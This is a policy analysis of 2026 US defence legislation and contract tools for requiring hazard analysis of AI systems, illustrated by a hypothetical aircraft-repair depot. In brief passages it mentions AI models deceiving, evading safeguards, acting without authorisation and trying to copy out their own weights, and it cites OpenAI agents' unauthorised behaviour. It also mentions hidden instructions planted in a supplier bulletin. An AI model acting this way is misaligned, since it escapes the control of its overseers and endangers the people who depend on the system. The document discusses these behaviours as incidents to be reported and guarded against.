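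The framework would cover only some of the hazards on the depot's shared list. It would clearly cover an intruder who deletes an inspection record and a supplier's bulletin with hidden instructions. Access controls might also prevent the agent from editing defect codes, a hazard the system itself causes. But a contractor could meet every security standard and still supply a program that cuts off long notes, a screen that hides defects and a model that misreads blank fields. Monitoring under Section 1512 might reveal such faults, but its purpose is to protect systems from corruption and manipulation.

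Section 1533, a separate and broader provision, requires a team within the department to develop a framework by June 2027 for assessing AI models, including their performance. This puts the work on the department as the buyer, which knows less about a commercial model than its developer does.

The policy under Section 1512 and a progress report to Congress under Section 1513 were both due by 16 June 2026. The department could meet the second deadline without binding any supplier to a contract rule, because Congress asked only for a report on the framework's status. In October, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand was still complaining to DefenseScoop that the Pentagon was moving towards deployment "without commonsense guardrails in place". She was promoting a bill at the time, so her complaint is weak evidence of how far the department had got.

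### Three bills from 2026

Senators introduced three bills in 2026 that would go further, each in a different direction.

| | Gillibrand's bill, June | Schiff's bill, June | Banks and Gillibrand's bill, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | High-consequence military uses of AI, and suppliers of frontier models | Mainly autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI | Large suppliers with AI contracts worth $100 million or more |
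| What the department must do | Test the system, record its failure modes and monitor it | Review weapons before development and before use, and test changes | Write reporting rules and voluntary guidance |
| What the contractor must do | Report incidents within 72 hours or seven days | The duties fall on the Secretary of Defense | Report security measures and incidents, and certify the information every 90 days |

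The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), Gillibrand's first bill, comes closest to requiring a hazard analysis for AI in general. Before a high-consequence system enters operational use, the department must test it under realistic conditions, including hostile ones where feasible. It must also have documented the system's missions, limitations, failure modes and assumptions, and prepared fallback procedures, logs and continuous monitoring. An official no lower than an under secretary of defence or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must confirm this in writing.

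Boeing's assessment of MCAS shows the value of recording assumptions as well as results, but the bill gives that task to the department and doesn't require the contractor to help. At the depot, government officials would have to list the failure modes of a language model they did not build, using whatever the contractor chose to tell them.

The bill may not cover the depot. Its definition of high-consequence uses mentions "mission-critical logistics and sustainment", which would fit aircraft repair. But the categories that the Secretary of Defense must designate are narrower: nuclear weapons, lethal targeting, some cyber operations, autonomous weapons and certain analysis of people in the United States. The depot's agent would qualify only if the Secretary added a category for it because a malfunction or misuse could cause death, serious injury or major mission failure.

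The duty of a company that supplies a frontier model would begin when a problem arises. It would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights, a foreign adversary's attempt to gain access, a compromised supply chain or corrupted training data. It would have seven days to report a material vulnerability or "materially concerning model behavior", which includes deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorised autonomous action. The clause would go into new contracts from 30 days after the bill became law, and into existing ones within 90 days.

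Gillibrand's June bill puts attacks and the system's own failures in one list of incidents, so the contractor largely does not have to decide whether an event is a matter of safety or security. The category for stolen weights includes a model that tries to copy its own weights out. If the bill had applied to OpenAI in 2026, the seven-day deadline might have started in late May, when staff first noticed its agents' unauthorised behaviour. The Pentagon could then have known about the problem a month before the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI might have argued that the behaviour did not yet look material, since the deadline depends on the department's guidance or on what a reasonable person would think.

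The seven-day reporting period is weak because it starts only at discovery. If the new model at the depot misreads blank inspection fields, the contractor must report this only after somebody notices it and recognises its importance. A contractor that never tests blank fields therefore has nothing to report. Requiring contractors to search for such faults would close that gap, and their reports would then show how well the search was working.

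#### Certification every 90 days

Gillibrand and the Republican senator Jim Banks introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act on 29 September. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill applies to a company only if it holds or seeks AI contracts with the department worth at least $100 million in total. The company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did.

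The second test usefully includes firms that build on another company's frontier model, but the first would probably exclude the depot's contractor. If that contract were worth $20 million, the contractor would be exempt even though its agent ran on the same model as a $150 million system.

Covered companies would report how they vet staff, control access, secure their supply chains and prevent the theft of model weights. They would submit this information with each bid and certify at least every 90 days that it was still accurate. Vincent reports that the bill also covers past incidents, including evasions of safeguards and unprompted autonomous actions. The 72-hour and seven-day deadlines for new incidents resemble those in Gillibrand's earlier bill.

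Regular certification is a good way to keep a file up to date, but the contractor could truthfully certify its description of passwords and staff checks while a new model misread the depot's inspection notes. A similar certificate for hazards would have to name the model version in use, list the changes since the last certificate and identify the hazards the contractor had reopened.

#### Weapons and the rule on updates

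Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, known as the HALO Act, contains the strongest requirements on system safety. The bill would require weapons that use AI to recommend or engage targets to have system safety and cybersecurity features that follow the Defense Department's instructions and military standards. It does not name MIL-STD-882E, but that is the department's standard for system safety.

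The bill also covers updates. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires a new review of substantially changed versions, but the department can rewrite the directive on its own. The bill would put a similar rule into law and require a new analysis, review and risk assessment before development and again before use. It would also require tests after each later change to check that critical safety features still worked, and a central collection of reports on failures and unintended behaviour. These are sensible duties for any AI system that could kill people, whether or not it is a weapon.

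The advance reviews would have broad exceptions, however. They would not apply to semi-autonomous weapons that cannot operate autonomously. With these weapons, a person picks the target, possibly on an AI's recommendation. An updated targeting program could therefore avoid the advance review even if its operator were tired, though the testing requirements would still apply.

Most of the HALO Act concerns weapons, but one provision would bar the department from using any AI, in logistics as well as combat, in a way that "poses an unacceptable level of risk to the safety of an individual". This would cover the depot's agent. However, the provision does not set an acceptable level of risk or require any analysis to determine whether a system exceeds it, so officials could hardly apply it before a crash.

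### What may reach the fiscal 2027 law

None of the three bills had become law by 4 December 2026. Bills like these seldom pass alone, so their sponsors usually try to add them to the annual defence act. Congress had not yet passed the act for fiscal 2027.

In July, Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* that the House had approved its version by 216 votes to 212. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes two AI provisions in the committee's text. One would set up a programme to record, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, including those that arise in development and procurement. The other would create a framework for deploying AI models quickly. Contractors could use the incident programme's record of accidents in their hazard analyses, but only if the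 department shared it with them.

The Senate Armed Services Committee advanced its own bill in June. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*, the bill would standardise how the department authorises systems on security grounds and prepare for the wide use of AI agents. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the committee also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records that a motion to move towards debate on the bill failed on 14 July, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against. Such motions need 60 votes to pass.

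By early December the two chambers were in the last stage of negotiations, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026). On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first step towards a vote on a package that might combine the defence act with government funding (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*, 2026). The main dispute was about money for the war with Iran. The final text could still include provisions from the AI bills, but Banks and Gillibrand introduced their bill more than three months after both committees had finished, so negotiators would have to add it during the final negotiations.

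Two House proposals suggest that lawmakers are reluctant to impose requirements on suppliers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Ronny Jackson offered in June, would have the department publish guidance on spies and disloyal staff at AI contractors, but contractors would not have to adopt any of it. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) explains that Section 803 of the House bill would limit the contract clauses the department can attach to commercial products. Since frontier models are commercial products, this could make it harder to require a hazard analysis.

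### The civilian clause on third-party models

In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which manages purchasing for much of the civilian government, proposed an AI clause for its main commercial product contracts. The clause covers government data, the origin and neutrality of AI systems, permitted uses and incident reports. It contains no general duty to search for hazards, but it does address cases where a contractor uses another company's model.

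The proposed clause makes the contractor responsible for the compliance of its AI providers, including those that have no contract with the government, so the government can hold one company to account. The contractor must obtain matching promises from each provider or replace it.

This arrangement would help the depot if the promises included notice of model updates. A small contractor may be unable to obtain such promises, but the department deals directly with several developers. It could agree standard terms on updates and known failure modes once with each developer, and let every contractor that builds on that developer's models rely on them.

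### Building the duty from existing contract tools

Even together, Section 1513 and the 2026 bills would not require the depot's contractor to look for self-caused hazards. They also would not prescribe a method for the search, require a new search when the model changes or have an outsider challenge the results. The department could fill most of these gaps with tools that its purchasing officials already use.

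1. The statement of work, which describes what the contractor must do, can cite MIL-STD-882E and name the tasks for analysing the whole system and updating that analysis after software changes.
2. The contract data requirements list sets out the documents that the contractor must deliver. It can include the control diagram, the hazard record and the test results, with a delivery date for each.
3. A configuration clause can name the exact model version that the government has accepted. The contractor may not replace it until an official has accepted the risk of the new version.
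4. The contractor's licence with the developer can require advance notice of updates, a description of known changes in behaviour and continued access to the old version while the analysis is under way.
5. Payment terms can release part of the price only when the hazard record is up to date, and the department can decline to extend a contract if it is not.

The clauses might work at the depot as follows, with invented dates. On 1 March the developer announces that it will replace the model on 30 April. The contractor tests the new version on 1,000 old maintenance notes and on 40 more with blank inspection fields. The new version treats 38 of the 40 blanks as "no defects found". The contractor adds a rule outside the model that grounds any aircraft with a blank inspection field, repeats the tests and updates the hazard record. An independent engineer checks the severity ratings, and the official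 with authority over that level of risk signs on 20 April.

If the developer refuses to describe what it changed, the contractor can still test the new version, but the missing information should count against that version. The military standard already treats unfinished software analysis as a risk that an official must accept, so the same approach would suit an unexplained update. The official could decide whether to accept the greater uncertainty or keep the old model. The department should find it easier to refuse an update on a classified network, because the developer cannot replace a model there as freely as it can on its public service.

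Under an other transaction agreement, the same terms could serve as milestones, and the department would make a payment once it had accepted the hazard analysis. Officials would have to negotiate these terms before signing, while several companies are still competing for the work, because a developer has little reason to accept new duties afterwards.

The department should also pay for the analysis separately. If the cost is part of a single price, the bidder that plans the least analysis can bid lowest. If the depot's contract were worth $20 million and set aside $600,000, or 3 per cent, for hazard analysis, bidders would compete on what they could find for that money, and a contractor could not increase its profit by leaving the work out.

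### Lessons from cybersecurity certification

The department has already tried to make thousands of contractors prove that they follow safety-related rules. Since the end of 2017, companies that handle certain sensitive defence information have had to meet 110 security requirements, but most assessed themselves. Under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), many of them will need an outside assessment every three years. The department began adding CMMC requirements to contracts in November 2025, relying mainly on self-assessments at first, and planned to start requiring outside certification more widely a year later.

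The department estimated that certification at the middle of the programme's three levels would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years. That figure leaves out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because companies already had to meet them. For a supplier earning $200,000 a year from defence work, the assessment would take up about a sixth of that revenue. An estimate for AI hazard analysis would need to include the cost of the analysis as well as the assessment, since most AI contractors have not already been doing the analysis.

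Self-assessment was cheaper but sometimes badly wrong. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that the defence contractor MORSECORP would pay $4.6 million to settle claims that it had misled the government about its cybersecurity. The company had reported a score of 104 in January 2021, on a scale from -203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant told it that its score was -142, but the company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena.

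The government could act because false statements to obtain federal money can bring heavy penalties under the False Claims Act. The Act would also apply to a false hazard certificate, which gives the person who signs it a reason to be careful. But the correction came almost two and a half years after the original score, and an aircraft could crash in that time. It might also be harder to prove that a hazard certificate was false. Anyone can check whether a company requires two-factor login, but a contractor that overlooked the blank fields could say it had searched in good faith.

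Assessors are scarce as well. The department expected more than 76,000 companies to need outside certification at the middle level, but fewer than 100 organisations were authorised to provide it when the rule took effect. If 100 organisations shared the work evenly over three years, each would have to assess about 250 companies a year, or roughly one every working day. People who understand both language models and system safety are probably even scarcer, so the department could not demand an outside assessor for every military chatbot.

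The requirement could begin with systems whose failure could kill someone. Assessors could review every hazard in the two worst severity categories and a random sample of the rest. A short self-assessment could be enough for a maintenance chatbot that only finds page numbers in a manual, as long as nobody later connected the chatbot to the repair queue.

### Slower adoption and departing suppliers

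Many people in the Pentagon would object that the armed forces do not have time for any new analysis. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called for the latest models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and judged that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment. If a hazard analysis delays a model and an adversary plans faster with a better one, American soldiers could die.

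That is a serious argument for some uses, but the harm from waiting depends on what happens in the meantime. At the depot, the old model can keep ranking repairs while the new one works on the same notes without affecting any aircraft. The only loss from the delay is then the difference in quality between the two versions. The contractor can also do most of the analysis before the first version enters service, then repeat its fixed tests and review its assumptions for each update. Thirty days may be enough for an update, though probably not for a system with a new task.

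Waiting can also be more dangerous than updating, for example if the new model corrects a serious fault in the old one. The contract should allow an urgent update in that case, with a senior official's signature and a deadline for completing the analysis. Gillibrand's June bill similarly lets the department notify Congress up to 48 hours after deployment in extraordinary circumstances, instead of 15 days before it.

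The other worry is that developers will stop selling to the Pentagon. A contract worth up to $200 million matters less to a company that spends billions on research than to a traditional defence firm, so the department cannot impose whatever terms it likes. But eight companies signed the May agreements, which gives the department alternatives if one refuses. Anthropic's exclusion followed a dispute over limits the company wanted to place on the department, so it is not evidence that safety duties drive suppliers away.

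Small contractors have a stronger complaint, because they lack the staff to take on a new duty and the bargaining power to get information from a developer. The $100 million threshold in the Banks and Gillibrand bill would exempt most of them. That may be reasonable for reports on insider threats, but a cracked blade is just as dangerous under a $20 million contract as under a larger one. For hazard analysis, it would be better to base the threshold on the worst loss the system could cause, and to have the department pay for the work and get the developer's information for the contractor.
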